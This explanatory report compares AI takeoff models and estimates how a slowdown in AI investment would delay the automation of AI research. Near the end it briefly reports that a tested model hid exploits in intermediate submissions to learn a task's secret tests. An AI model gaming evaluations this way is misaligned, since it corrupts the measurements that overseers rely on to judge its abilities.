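# How a slowdown in AI investment interacts with the automation of AI research in takeoff models

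## What is a compute-centric takeoff model, and where does investment enter it?

A compute-centric takeoff model is a quantitative forecast of AI progress. It rests on one simplifying idea: the capability of AI systems depends on how much computing goes into them and on how efficiently the algorithms use that computing. Forecasters use such models to estimate when AI will take over the work of AI researchers, and how fast AI will improve from then on. What separates them from a plain extrapolation is the research feedback, the loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The capability level at which a modeller lets this loop become strong is the automation threshold, and takeoff is the period from that threshold to some stated higher level. (A sharp threshold is a convenience. In reality automation creeps in task by task.)

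Investment is a basic input to these models because it pays for chips. Its effect is hard to predict because AI also helps automate AI research, and withholding a dollar before this feedback is strong may slow progress by a different amount than withholding it afterwards.

Six models matter most here. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, presented the Full Takeoff Model, which simulates the world economy as AI gradually takes over research on software and chips. *GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, also covers the whole economy, but an optimising planner decides how much of the economy's output goes into AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a forecast for a single leading developer, built around the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of that developer's coding work. Thomas Kwa reduced this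 model from 33 parameters to eight in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, leave out AI that does research and ask how slower growth in computing affects the existing trend. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), start at the point where AI already does the research, and assume no additional chips.

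The approach grew out of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain. The report treated better algorithms as extra computing and put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050.

### Effective compute

The common yardstick is effective compute: physical computing (C) multiplied by software efficiency (S). Software efficiency is the amount of capability that current algorithms draw from one unit of computing, relative to a base year. In Davidson's example, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so S has risen from 1 to 10. Physical computing is itself a product, of dollars spent and computing per dollar, which gives three factors:

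effective compute = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add if measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year (0.54 orders of magnitude) and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold (0.17). Together these give 0.72, or a factor of 5.2, which is close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly, though the series do not all cover the same years. For software, Whitfill and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.5 a year, which adds another 0.54. On these figures, effective compute grows by about 1.26 orders of magnitude a year, or 18-fold (our arithmetic), and rising spending accounts for a little over two fifths of that growth in orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden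 use a rounder and lower figure of about tenfold.

The software term is by far the least certain of the three. The 95 per cent interval around the estimate of 3.5 runs from roughly 2 to 37. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of innovations that help more at larger training scales. If so, S and C are not fully separable, and a developer who stops scaling up would also lose part of what the models count as software progress.

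In *GATE*, better software makes every chip already in the data centre more effective, while better hardware helps only developers who buy new chips. A developer that stops buying chips therefore no longer benefits from advances in chip design.

If spending stopped growing and the other two terms kept growing at their current rates, effective compute would still grow about fivefold a year. But software progress would probably slow, because finding better algorithms also takes compute.

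### The law of software progress

For this part the modellers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas in general. In its simplest form, with experiments as the only input, it reads:

growth rate of S = k × C^ε / S^β

Here C is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The compute elasticity ε is the percentage by which research output rises when compute rises by one per cent. The difficulty exponent β measures how quickly further gains become harder as software improves. Software therefore improves faster when researchers run more experiments, but each improvement slows later progress. Whitfill and colleagues use this equation unchanged. *GATE* uses an equation of the same form, with dollars of research spending in place of compute for experiments.

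To illustrate with our own round numbers rather than estimates, suppose ε and β are both 0.5 and software improves at a starting rate of fourfold a year. Quadrupling compute doubles the top of the fraction, and quadrupling software doubles the bottom. If a developer's compute also grows fourfold a year, the two changes cancel and software keeps improving fourfold a year. If compute is held fixed instead, the next fourfold improvement takes 1.4 years, the one after it 2.9 and the one after that 5.8. Software keeps improving, but each fourfold improvement takes twice as long as the previous one.

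Whitfill and colleagues derive the general result that, in the long run, software grows at ε/β times the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of software. In their model, it also halves the growth rate of capability, which they measure by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes in half of its attempts.

When funding slows, software progress continues at its old pace at first and then slows gradually, because it depends on the *level* of compute, which doesn't change abruptly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months at the current rate of compute growth, and somewhat longer in a slowdown.

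### Closing the loop

People do research as well as chips, and increasingly AI does. METR's version adds both:

growth rate of S = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ε / S^β

L is human research labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. (Kwa writes ζ for ε.) L is divided by 1 − f because human researchers can concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks almost instantly, the human staff can all work on the other half and get through twice as much. With 90 per cent of tasks automated they get through ten times as much, and with 99 per cent a hundred times. Kwa guesses that f was between 25 and 50 per cent in January 2026, which makes researchers 1.33 to 2 times as productive as they would be without AI.

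The model has a feedback loop because f rises with effective compute. Better software raises S × C, so AI can do more of the research. This frees human labour for the rest, and software improves faster. The rise in f follows an S-shaped curve, but Kwa is very unsure how steep it is. Going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes somewhere between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

Automation speeds up software progress by less than the hundredfold figure suggests, because the exponent α shrinks its effect. With α at 0.2 and ε at 0.7, near the middle of METR's ranges, going from no automation to 90 per cent multiplies the growth rate of software by 1.6. Doubling the compute for experiments does the same (our arithmetic, with human labour and the level of software unchanged). These values suggest that money remains very important even late in the process, but that conclusion depends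 on the relative weight of labour and compute in research, which nobody has firmly established. METR's ranges give labour between 12 and 35 per cent of the combined weight, while Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI of about 67 per cent. If the higher figure is right, automation speeds up progress far more, and a shortage of chips for experiments slows it less.

A forecast can still depend heavily on compute when labour has a large share in research. When Whitfill and colleagues included human staff in their equation with a share of 67 per cent, halving the growth of compute lowered the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without staff. The difference is small because compute enters their model through both experiments and training, and the labour share affects only the experiments. Their calculation does not count AI as labour, which could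 change the result. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that whether the loop can keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips depends on whether doubling the cumulative research input more than doubles software.

### Three routes for money

Investment reaches this loop through larger training runs, through more experiments and through more copies of AI researchers.

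Investment widens the range of tasks that AI can do most directly through training. A larger training run immediately raises the effective compute of the newest model, without requiring any new discoveries. As *GATE* explains, training is also a fixed cost, because a developer pays for it once and can then copy the model freely. Letting a smaller model compute for longer on each task can make up for a smaller training run, but replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes one to two orders of magnitude of running compute, and the substitution works only for a few orders of magnitude.

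Experiments work more slowly, through S. Davidson treats the chips that run them like factory machinery that neither people nor AI can replace, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could end up waiting for computing time. Experiments probably use far more compute than training does. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training accounts for only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute.

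The modellers disagree most about the value of running more copies of an AI researcher. Twice the chips can run twice as many copies, and better software lets each chip run more. In the Full Takeoff Model, the share of the world's computing that runs AIs for software research rises to a cap of about 20 per cent, yet Davidson found that a lack of computing to run AIs rarely held automation back. Kwa goes further and assumes that tasks AI can do are never the bottleneck. Extra copies therefore add nothing in METR's model, and a funding shortfall slows progress only by limiting the computing available for training and experiments.

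All three uses need the same chips, so a developer short of money can move computing from one use to another. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming fixed proportions. Investment also pays salaries, and they point out that growth in hiring and computing would plausibly slow together, since the same investors fund both.

### Slowdown, freeze, cut

In a slowdown, compute grows more slowly than before. In a freeze it stops growing, and in a cut it falls below its present level. All three terms refer to the amount of compute, not to budgets. A flat budget leads to a slowdown rather than a freeze, because at the current rate of improvement in chips, a developer who spends the same inflation-adjusted sum on new chips every year gets 49 per cent more compute than the year before. To buy the same amount of compute each year, the developer would have to shrink the budget by about a third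 annually (our arithmetic), and even then its total compute would grow for as long as the older chips kept running.

The table continues the small case from above, again using our own arithmetic. Compute and software both start at 1, ε and β are both 0.5, and software initially improves fourfold a year. We leave out human and AI labour, and use the same compute figure for training and experiments.

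| Path of compute | Compute after 1, 2 and 3 years | Software after 3 years | Years until effective compute is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged growth (4× a year) | 4, 16, 64 | 64 | 1.7 |
| Slowdown (2× a year) | 2, 4, 8 | 22 | 2.6 |
| Freeze | 1, 1, 1 | 9.5 | 13 |
| Cut (halved at once, then flat) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.1 | 27 |

Going from a slowdown to a freeze lengthens the wait much more than going from unchanged growth to a slowdown. With compute flat, all further progress has to come from software, which becomes harder to improve. Growth in research labour would shorten the long waits in the bottom rows, perhaps by a great deal if the labour is AI. A cut leaves a developer with the models it has already trained, but reduces its capacity to train new ones, run experiments and run AI workers.

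The baselines used to measure the effect of an investment slowdown already include slowing compute growth. In Kwa's baseline, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold a year, with the rate falling to 1.25-fold by 2058. The AI Futures Project also expects a significant chance that limits on chip production, investment, hiring or energy will slow growth. Any effect of a funding shock in these models is in addition to this expected slowing.

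### Shift and stretch

Slower investment can delay the later stages of AI progress in two ways. A shift starts takeoff later and leaves its length unchanged. A stretch makes takeoff itself longer. With invented dates:

| | Automation threshold | Higher capability level | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years |
| Shift | 2032 | 2035 | 3 years |
| Stretch | 2030 | 2036 | 6 years |
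| Shift and stretch | 2032 | 2038 | 6 years |

A shift gives people more time before AI starts doing the research, while a stretch gives them more time after it starts, when there is more to see and react to.

Comparisons between models need care because their takeoffs begin and end at different points. Davidson measures from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The AI Futures Project usually measures from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, which is far beyond Davidson's endpoint. Kwa says explicitly that his model forecasts when automation arrives, not the takeoff that follows, so it can provide evidence about whether an investment slowdown would delay automation, but little about whether it would lengthen the takeoff.

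## How does the Full Takeoff Model treat investment before and after AI "wakes up" investors?

Kwa's model stops roughly where takeoff begins. The Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson published in June 2023, continues until AI can do all cognitive work and has an explicit rule for how investors respond. Spending on AI grows at roughly its historical pace until AI reaches a certain capability. Investors then "wake up" to what AI could be worth, and spending grows about as fast as the world can make chips and train researchers. The effect of a funding slowdown therefore depends on whether it comes before or after wake-up.

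### One step of the simulation

The simulation repeats the same calculation at each small time step. The calculation starts with the effective compute of the world's largest training run, which determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In Davidson's best guess, a run equivalent to 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can perform 20 per cent of tasks, and a run equivalent to 10^36 produces AI that can perform all of them. A task counts as automated only if there are also enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who now does it.

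Automation then raises output in software research, in hardware research and in the rest of the economy. *Takeoff speeds report*, the long text behind the 2023 summary, gives a simplified version of the equation for software research:

research input = L^(1 − f) × A^f

L is again human researchers and f is the automated share of tasks. A is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. Research input grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of L and A, with the weight shifting entirely from L to A as f goes from zero to one. Since A grows much faster than L, research speeds up as f rises. The complete model adds bottlenecks. When AI has automated half of all tasks, output at least doubles but can't rise more than about eightfold, however many AIs work on the automated half.

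At the end of the step, the simulation updates software, chips and world output. Higher output raises spending on AI. If automation lifts the growth of the world economy from 3 to 7 per cent a year, for example, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. The next step begins with a larger training run, which can automate more tasks.

### What changes at wake-up

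In the best-guess version, wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6 per cent of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that firms could make the necessary changes within a year and would profit from doing so. *Takeoff speeds report* values the automation of 1 per cent of tasks at about $500 billion a year, so 6 per cent would be worth about $3 trillion a year (our arithmetic). When Davidson wrote, the world was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI software and hardware. He thought investors would rush to spend more once they saw how much larger the potential value was.

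The table gives his central estimates as continuous growth rates, which are lower than the equivalent annual rates. A continuous rate of 22 per cent adds 25 per cent in a year, and a rate of 97 per cent multiplies spending by 2.6.

| | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| People and equipment in hardware research | about 4% a year | about 17% a year |
| People in software research | about 20% a year | about 25% a year |
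| Spending on the largest training run | up 400-fold from 2022 to 2030, then in step with the world's supply of chips | about 97% a year at first, later about 22% |

Software research hardly changes pace, because it was already growing quickly. The big changes are in hardware research and in training.

Training spending grows quickly at first because developers can both buy from a growing supply of chips and devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single run. Davidson writes that this share rises about threefold a year after wake-up, but he also gives its growth rate as 72 per cent, which by his own definition is only a doubling. *Takeoff speeds report* gives 75 per cent in one place and 110 per cent, a tripling, in another. The discrepancy has a limited effect because the share soon reaches a cap of about a tenth of the world's chips. If the share has to grow tenfold to reach the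 cap, that takes about two years at the higher rate and three at the lower one (our arithmetic). From then on, training runs can grow only as fast as chip production.

The 22 per cent figure for chip production is a guess more about how fast factories can expand than about how much investors will spend. It draws on the revenue growth of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (14 to 29 per cent a year), the growth of munitions production in the Second World War (mostly 20 to 45 per cent) and the time it takes to build a chip factory. *Takeoff speeds report* argues that after wake-up, money is no longer the main constraint. Nobody could have bought $100 billion worth of AI chips in 2022, because Nvidia's data-centre business sold only about $10 billion worth a year. On this view, a modest fall in investors' enthusiasm after wake-up might have little effect, as long as demand still exceeded supply.

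Money for hardware research takes much longer to have an effect. In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative research spending on chips brings about five doublings of computing per dollar. If growth in annual spending jumps from 5 to 17 per cent, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10 per cent a year. Three years after wake-up, computing per dollar would be improving at about 36 per cent a year, compared with 26 before and 88 in the long run (our arithmetic, assuming 5.2 doublings per doubling of cumulative research and no automation). A takeoff of three to five years would be over before most of the additional human research on chips affected computing per dollar.

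As more tasks are automated, AI's own contribution gradually overtakes that of human investment. *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that, if effective compute grows at 100 per cent a year, this happens when about 25 per cent of tasks are automated for both kinds of research, and about 45 per cent for spending on chips. Bottlenecks would raise these figures somewhat. Takeoff begins at 20 per cent in this model, so decisions about human investment still have more influence than AI's contribution when it starts, and this lasts longest for spending on chips.

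### How the estimate went from eight years to three

The length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to perform all tasks than to perform 20 per cent of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. Comparing successive language models suggested about five to him, while comparing brain size and ability among humans and other animals suggested about two. He then built up his estimate of takeoff in stages.

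| Version | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, human investment only | 4 | about 8 years |
| Full model, human investment only | 4 | about 12 years |
| Full model with automation | 4 | about 5 years |
| Monte Carlo median | 3.3 | about 3 years |

The toy model describes a world in which people build ever better AI but use it only for demonstrations. Putting more of the world's chips into the largest run covers one order of magnitude of the four-order gap. Software, better chips and higher chip production supply the other three at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which takes seven or eight years. If the gap were two orders of magnitude, concentrating the chips would cover half of it, and Davidson estimates that takeoff would last two to three years.

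Modelling human investment in more detail lengthens takeoff to 12 years. The full simulation includes frictions that the toy model omits. For instance, it distinguishes the chips produced in a given year from the stock already in use, adds a delay between designing and manufacturing a chip, and reduces the benefit of having many researchers work in parallel.

Adding automation shortens the estimate to five years, because AI now speeds up both the research that improves it and the economy that pays for it. This is by far the largest change in the sequence. But the five-year figure is not an estimate of what automation could do with flat funding. It still depends on the investment surge, since wake-up at 6 per cent comes well before takeoff begins at 20 per cent.

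The last reduction, to about three years, has little to do with investment. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different parameter values and redrew any combination which implied that AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of research and development. This excluded many cases that combined a large gap with modest requirements for full automation. The median gap fell to 3.3 orders of magnitude and takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI automates research more easily than other work removed roughly another year. The results vary widely, with takeoff lasting less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

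### Slower funding also postpones the surge

AI capability triggers wake-up in this model, and capability depends partly on funding. If funding slows early on, AI takes longer to reach the 6 per cent level, so the surge in funding also comes later. Conversely, *Takeoff speeds report* mentions that scaling up training runs early might itself cause wake-up and bring advanced AI forward by many years.

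Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI is two orders of magnitude of effective compute away from wake-up. If spending on the largest run doubles every year, and better software and chips together contribute as much again, wake-up comes after 3.3 years. If spending instead grows by 41 per cent a year, half as fast in orders of magnitude, while software and chips improve as before, wake-up comes after 4.4 years. By then, spending has risen less than fivefold in the slower case and 29-fold in the faster case, partly because the faster case has already had more than a year of surging investment. These figures are our arithmetic and assume that spending grows at the table's rate of 97 per cent after wake-up.

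In this example, wake-up and everything after it happen 1.1 years later, provided that investors behave the same way once they wake up. The effect may not be purely a delay, because slower spending before wake-up can leave more room to expand the largest training run afterward, which would speed up takeoff.

A slowdown after wake-up instead makes AI cross the gap more slowly. To represent one, a user has to override the growth rates in the right-hand column of the table.

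### How sensitive is takeoff to the investment assumptions?

Davidson changed one parameter at a time from a conservative to an aggressive value and ranked the parameters by their effect on the length of takeoff. The compute needed for full automation had the largest effect, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for doing research in parallel, and the returns to software research. No investment growth rate was in the top seven.

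This is some evidence that takeoff in the model doesn't depend heavily on any single kind of investment. It is weaker evidence about a general funding slowdown, in which several kinds would fall at once. Davidson expected them to move together and built a strong correlation between them into the Monte Carlo analysis. The ranking also concerns how long takeoff lasts, and a parameter with little effect on that could still delay the start by years.

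*Takeoff speeds report* gives plausible ranges for growth after wake-up: 10 to 40 per cent for chip production and 15 to 40 per cent for software research. The following figures are our own rough calculations using the toy model. They assume that developers can still increase the share of chips in the largest run tenfold, that the other three orders of magnitude accumulate at 0.4 a year in the central case, and that AI automates nothing.

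| Growth after wake-up | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Central estimates | 7.5 years |
| Chip production at the bottom of its range | 8.6 years |
| Chip production and software research both at the bottom | 10 years |
| Both at the top | 5.4 years |

Slower growth in chip production adds about a year on its own, but when software research slows too, takeoff lengthens by about a third. The calculation can't show how much of this difference would remain once AI was doing much of the research.

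### What the model leaves out

The weakest part of the model, for this question, is its account of investors. Davidson calls his assumptions about how they behave before and after wake-up "hacky". Money could come from AI companies' revenues or from outsiders impressed by demonstrations, and he models neither in detail. Unlike *GATE*, the model has no planner who compares the cost of a training run with its likely return. It uses one set of growth rates before wake-up and another after, with no rule for what happens when disappointed investors withdraw. Researchers can therefore use the model to help work out the consequences of an assumed slowdown, but not to estimate how likely one is or whether funding would recover afterwards.

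The 6 per cent threshold is also hard to test, because nobody has a good way to measure what share of cognitive tasks AI could perform. Investors may also respond earlier or more gradually than the model assumes. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, which is already faster than the 2.6-fold growth implied by the table for the period after wake-up. If real investors woke up before AI could automate 6 per cent of tasks, a slowdown today would interrupt a surge already under way, and the model's description of the period before wake-up would no longer apply.

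The model also leaves out several delays. It assumes that companies put new AI to work at once and that people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to other tasks. Davidson thought that these delays, together with unmodelled work such as gathering data, would generally make takeoff about 30 per cent longer. He also raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than one year by about ten percentage points, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. His own median for the length of takeoff stayed at three years. He expected only short delays in the activities that matter most for the feedback loop, AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and don't have to win over customers.

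Critics of the model give further reasons to expect longer timelines. One is that automation may add less to output than the model supposes. A company can profit by replacing a worker with AI that does the job slightly worse but costs far less, and the displaced worker may not find equally productive work. A smaller economy would have less to spend on chips and research. AI investment can still rise if it takes a larger share of the economy, and the model relies on this kind of growth. By the crossover estimates above, AI's effect on the economy becomes the main source of growth in chip spending only after AI has automated about 45 per cent of tasks, so this objection matters most late in takeoff.

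Another criticism is that the model overestimates how much adding researchers helps. By default, doubling research effort at any one time multiplies useful effort by 1.6, because some of the work overlaps. Critics argue for a factor as low as 1.07, because rival companies and countries duplicate each other's work and hype attracts investors who can't judge a project. They calculated that this would delay full automation by five years, from 2040 to 2045. Defenders of the model found a delay of only two or three years with other settings, and pointed out that most research fields have the same kinds of waste. They also questioned whether the penalty for overlapping work applies to AI that makes each existing researcher faster, since that doesn't add people working in parallel.

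*Takeoff speeds report* seems to give a better answer. The historical record shows how much progress followed from a given growth in research spending. If the model's penalty is too mild and more of that spending was wasted, the useful part must have been more productive, and the two corrections cancel out in the long-run forecast. A harsher penalty still makes progress respond more slowly when spending accelerates, which weakens the early effect of the surge at wake-up. But making the penalty harsher without also raising the estimated returns to research exaggerates the delay.

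The critics have stronger arguments about the supply of chips and data. A war over Taiwan could stop production at TSMC, which makes most of the world's leading chips, and a model in which chip production grows steadily after wake-up doesn't account for such an event. The risk to AI development would shrink as comparable factories opened elsewhere, but that takes years. Good training data could also become scarce because of copyright disputes or because AI-generated text fills the internet, though AI might also produce useful data. Davidson accepts that, because his model leaves out data, the true takeoff could be slower or faster than it predicts. The critics also doubted that models of the 2020 type could learn to reason abstractly, but their evidence came from systems available in 2023 and is now too old to be very informative.

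### The 2023 dates, and what has changed since

The model's calendar dates are now mainly of historical interest. In the median run from 2023, AI became able to automate all cognitive tasks in 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's biological anchors framework under the same assumptions about training requirements. Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to AI speeding up research and the economy before full automation, and about two to faster growth in training spending. His dates depended heavily on how much compute full automation would require. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 operations with 2020 algorithms, the median date moved earlier, to 2033, and the median takeoff shrank from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

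His assumptions about the speed of progress now look low. He assumed that software efficiency would double about every 2.2 years after wake-up, deliberately halving the rate researchers had measured in image recognition. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, though uncertain, is that it grows 3.5-fold a year. If effective compute keeps growing by 1.26 orders of magnitude a year, the combined rate in the first section, it will cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in 3.2 years with no further acceleration from automation, compared with eight years in the toy model. But that pace requires spending on the largest run to rise about fiftyfold in that time. With flat spending and the same progress in software and chips, crossing the gap would take 5.6 years, or longer if a shortage of chips for experiments slowed software progress (our arithmetic).

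## How much does slower investment delay the start of automation?

In the Full Takeoff Model, the effect of a funding slowdown depends on many assumptions about chips, workers and investors. Whitfill and colleagues need far fewer because they ask only how much later AI will manage tasks of a given length if a developer's computing grows more slowly. They leave out AI that does research, so their answer covers only the run-up to automation. They also don't say what task length would count as automation, so this section uses tasks that take a person a month as a rough stand-in, though an AI that can do month-long programming tasks might still be unable to run a research project.

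### From computing to task length

Whitfill and colleagues assume that METR's time horizon depends only on the effective compute of the training run. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by one per cent. Then, with continuous growth rates:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of S)

They estimate γ at about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes roughly 4.6 times as much effective compute (our arithmetic).

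Software efficiency, S, follows the law of software progress from the first section, so in the long run it grows at ε/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If it grows faster than that, gains get harder more quickly than the extra experiments can offset, and progress slows; if it grows more slowly, progress speeds up.

Since the model assumes that training and experiments take fixed shares of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate, and the two steps combine:

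growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + ε/β) × growth of compute

This is why halving compute growth also halves the growth of the time horizon. If γ stays the same, a forecaster can apply this result using the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth, without knowing ε or β.

Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that γ has been constant. Compute growth didn't slow in those years, so the claim that a slowdown would *cause* slower progress comes from their equations rather than from observation. Research staff also grew quickly, so a theory in which staff drove progress might fit the same trends.

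### The test on Llama and Qwen

One part of the theory can be tested without a slowdown. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models that use the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes that the developer trained in nearly the same way. They inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

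Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points, and gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. A single slope for all of them then explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation (the shared-slope R²). The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, leaving the larger models with less data relative to their size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same training loss, which raised the shared-slope R² to 94.9 per cent.

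This is decent evidence for a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, but only for the link between training compute and task length. The algorithms within each family are fixed, so the comparison doesn't test whether software progress follows experiment compute, which is the more contestable half of the argument. Two families are also a small sample, and their time horizons were far shorter than those in the forecast. A slightly curved line fits the adjusted data even better, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

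### The forecast delays

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 and compared its growth with growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models. They then applied the ratio between the two growth rates to the company's spending projections up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that from 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 pace. In this projection, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

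| Milestone | Delay compared with the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | about 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | about 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If growth halves at the start of 2028, every remaining year of progress takes two. A milestone originally due at the start of 2029 then arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2033 arrives five years late. AI reaches any given task length at 80 per cent reliability later than at 50 per cent, so the slowdown delays the 80 per cent milestone more.

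If γ falls as compute rises, as in the curved fit, the delays grow. AI then becomes able to do one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability seven years late instead of two, because this takes more compute and so more of the wait falls within the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main estimates as a lower bound if returns to compute are diminishing and an upper bound if they are increasing.

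### What research labour changes

The assumption that matters most for automation is that experiments are the only input to software research, so adding researchers, human or AI, would not speed it up. With compute fixed, software progress has to slow down however capable AI becomes, which rules out software-only acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the model is accurate only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an acceleration begins. Their estimated delays could therefore be reasonable for the last milestones before automation but badly wrong for the first ones after it. If AI already contributes a lot to research before automation, the delays are too long for the earlier milestones too.

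Their appendix version with human staff has this long-run equation:

growth of S = r × [(1 − share) × growth of experiment compute + share × growth of labour]

"Share" is labour's weight in research. The constant r compares the combined returns to both inputs with the rate at which further gains become harder, and has the same role as ε/β in the simpler version. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use a share of 0.67, an r of 0.95 and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year.

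Software can now keep improving without more compute. If compute were frozen while staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, software efficiency would still rise by about 35 per cent a year in the long run. But the time horizon would take about five years to double, because training runs would no longer grow. We calculated these figures and those in the next paragraph from the appendix's values.

Suppose the growth rate of compute halves, from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold. To keep software improving at its old pace, research labour would have to grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold, which a company could conceivably achieve by hiring aggressively. Keeping the time horizon growing at its old pace is much harder, because better software would also have to make up for smaller training runs. Research labour would then have to grow about 8.4-fold a year. No company can hire that fast for long, but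 AI might supply the labour. Under METR's rule that human effort concentrates on the tasks AI can't do, going from 50 to 90 per cent automation multiplies effective labour by five. Combined with normal hiring, this would nearly suffice for one year. Repeating the gain the next year would require going from 90 to about 98 per cent automation.

The result depends heavily on labour's share, for which there is new but very rough evidence. OpenAI asked 101 of its research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their AI coding agents. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's staff or 30 per cent of its compute, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the two losses would be equally harmful, labour's share is about 0.41 (our arithmetic, using the appendix's way of combining labour and compute).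 That is below the 0.67 that Whitfill and colleagues use and above METR's range. A lower share makes a compute slowdown more damaging. But the employees were guessing about a three-month loss, and the trade-off could be quite different over several years.

A developer short of compute could also move some of it from experiments to training. If training starts with a tenth of research compute and the developer raises that to a fifth, training compute doubles while experiments lose only 11 per cent of theirs. By our arithmetic, this makes the time horizon about 30 per cent longer in the simpler version of the model, with an ε/β of 0.95. At the historical pace, the time horizon grows that much in less than three months, so the shift would offset little of a slowdown lasting years.

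### Measured task lengths in 2026

The baseline trend comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025), which found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days (METR, 2026).

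Measurements from 2026 lie above this trend. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from o3's in April 2025, it would not have reached that length until November 2026 (our arithmetic). But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The seven-month trend would have given 4.9 hours in February, close to the bottom of that interval. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests gave little evidence of where its abilities ended. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

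Later measurements haven't settled the matter. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. For instance, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

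METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot and describes continued exponential progress on some capabilities. AI did worse at tasks that need judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models came closer than those of a year before.

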